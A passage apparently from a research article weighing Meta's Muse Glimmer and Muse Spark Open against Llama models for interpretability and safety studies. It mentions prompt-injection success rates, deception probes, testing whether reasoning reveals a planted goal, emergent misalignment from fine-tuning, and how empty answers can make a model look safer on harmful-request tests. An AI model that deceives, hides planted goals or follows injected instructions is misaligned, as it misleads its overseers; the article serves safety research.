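|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 59 GB | 140 GB |
| Layers | 32 | 52 | 80 |
| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 | 6,656 | 8,192 |
| Base model released? | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Can answer without reasoning first? | Yes | Not with its standard settings | Yes |
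| Licence | Llama | Apache 2.0 | Llama |

A group that needed two 80 GB GPUs for Llama 3.3 70B needs only one for Muse Glimmer, with about 20 GB to spare. Long texts also take up much less of that space. Three-quarters of the layers look back over only the last 2,048 tokens, and each layer stores a quarter as many numbers per token as in Llama 3 70B. The 13 layers that see the whole text need

13 × 2 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.013 MB per token,

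compared with 0.33 MB for the Llama model. For a text of 131,072 tokens, Muse Glimmer needs about 1.8 GB of working memory, including a small fixed amount for the other layers. Llama 3 70B would need 43 GB.

Students who ran Llama 3.1 8B on a 24 GB graphics card would have to use a compressed version of the new model. Meta offers a 17 GB 4-bit version, which lowered average scores on 15 benchmarks by 1%. That loss is small for someone studying the model's answers, but someone training a probe should check that compression has not changed the internal activity the probe reads.

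Muse Glimmer is far more capable than its size might suggest. It scored 83.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 89.5% for the original Muse Spark, and beat both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on 12 of 24 varied benchmarks. Meta built it to act as an agent, which makes it useful for studying risks that were hard to examine in older Llama models. For example, in one test, attackers who planted instructions in material the model had to read succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen.

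#### Obstacles to repeating Llama studies

The greatest obstacle for existing methods is that Muse Glimmer always reasons before it answers. Many deception probes read a statement that researchers place directly after the prompt, where Muse Glimmer would normally start reasoning. Users can reduce or cap the reasoning but, according to the model card, cannot turn it off with the usual settings. A researcher with the weights could write a prompt that skips the reasoning, but Meta did not train the model to work that way, so researchers might learn little about its normal behaviour. Armstrong avoided this problem with Qwen3 by turning its reasoning off.

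The reasoning can also skew safety benchmark results without producing an error. Meta warns that if Muse Glimmer runs out of tokens while reasoning, it returns no answer. On a mathematics test the empty answer counts as a mistake, but on a test of harmful requests a grader would probably mark it as harmless, which would make the model look safer than it is.

The model's written reasoning is an advantage for some research. A lab could test whether the reasoning reveals a planted goal, or whether a probe detects a lie before the lie appears there. Llama 3.3 70B is less suitable for this because it wasn't trained to reason at length before answering.

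Muse Glimmer also seems to lack a base model. Meta's list of the released files, *Muse Glimmer*, labels one of them "Base model", but the model card describes that file as the full-precision version of the finished model. "Base" probably means only that Meta made the compressed files from it. Researchers who need to see the effect of tuning would still do better with Llama 3.1 8B.

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and researchers can now examine Muse Spark Open, a close relative of that teacher. They never had comparable access to Llama 4 Behemoth. If a lab finds unusual behavior in Muse Glimmer, it can check for the same behavior in Muse Spark Open. The comparison is imperfect because Muse Spark Open has had extra safety training and may not come from the version that Meta used as the teacher.

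Hugging Face (2026) supported the model at launch in its transformers library, which many interpretability researchers use. Every layer uses some form of attention, so standard adapters should reach the whole model, unlike those that missed much of Qwen3.8 27B. But researchers still have to rebuild their other tools, as they would for any new model.

A lab with Llama 3.3 70B results therefore has little reason to switch models quickly. Muse Glimmer is a strong candidate for new work on reasoning models and agents, though Qwen and Gemma offer similar models in more sizes. Muse Glimmer is a weaker replacement for Llama 3.1 8B, mainly because it needs more memory and has no base model.

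No published safety study seems to have used the internals of either new Meta model by early December. This is weak evidence against the models, because studies take time to design and write up, and Muse Glimmer was less than four months old and Muse Spark Open only seven weeks old. Muse Glimmer does have users. Hugging Face showed 521,000 downloads for its main version, a figure that normally covers one month. Llama 3.1 8B has averaged 6.9 million a month since its release.

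### The dispute over very large open models

If safety researchers mostly use models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, Muse Glimmer could matter more to them than Muse Spark Open, and Meta could keep its largest models closed without harming their work much. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2025, after DeepSeek published its large models V3 and R1.

Sceptics pointed out that hardly any safety researchers were using those weights. Most used an 8B model distilled from R1 or QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The sceptics argued that a developer could keep its large models closed and still give researchers most of the benefit by opening small ones. Small models would also become dangerous somewhat later than large ones. They added that developers could remove biology from the small models' training data, because customers who wanted a broadly capable model would choose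 a larger one anyway.

Others agreed that the large models had seen little use so far but expected their value to grow as the tools for studying them improved. They noted that researchers already used Llama 70B, and they predicted a gradual move to somewhat larger models.

Most of the 2026 studies still fit the sceptics' description. AuditBench and the main studies of deception probes used no Llama model above 70B, and the researchers found plenty to study at that size.

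Safety researchers now use very large models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested deception probes on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. A lab limited to small models could have concluded from the insecure-code experiment that emergent misalignment occurred only in GPT-4o. But researchers could study the effect in small models by training them on bad medical advice instead of insecure code.

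The tools for running models have also improved. Running a model usually requires keeping all its weights in memory. In November 2026, Ziadé described in *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* how to avoid this for a mixture-of-experts model by reading experts from the computer's solid-state drive when a token needs them. The software generated text within 6% of the speed of a program designed for such models.

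It wouldn't yet make Muse Spark Open practical on a laptop. At 4 bits, the parameters the model uses for one token take up 21 GB. If a drive reads 7 GB a second and the computer keeps nothing in memory between tokens, each token takes 3 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 50 minutes. Keeping the most used experts in memory would speed this up. A researcher could examine a few dozen answers this way, but an audit on the scale of AuditBench would still need GPUs.

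The sceptics' argument about misuse has proved weaker than their observation about research habits. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on virology, well above the 26.1% of Llama 4 Maverick, a model more than 13 times its size that came out 16 months earlier. Small models lag behind large ones, but not by much. Meta also doesn't seem to have removed most biology from the training data, since Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, against 89.1% for Kimi K3. Releasing the weights of only small models delays misuse somewhat, but a developer would have to filter the training data to delay it much longer.

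A good 30B model is probably more useful than an 816B one for most of the work once done on Llama. Researchers need the larger model to check whether a finding holds at scale and to study behaviour that smaller models don't show. Few labs need it every day, so a shared service that hosted Muse Spark Open and let researchers read its internal activity could meet much of the demand.
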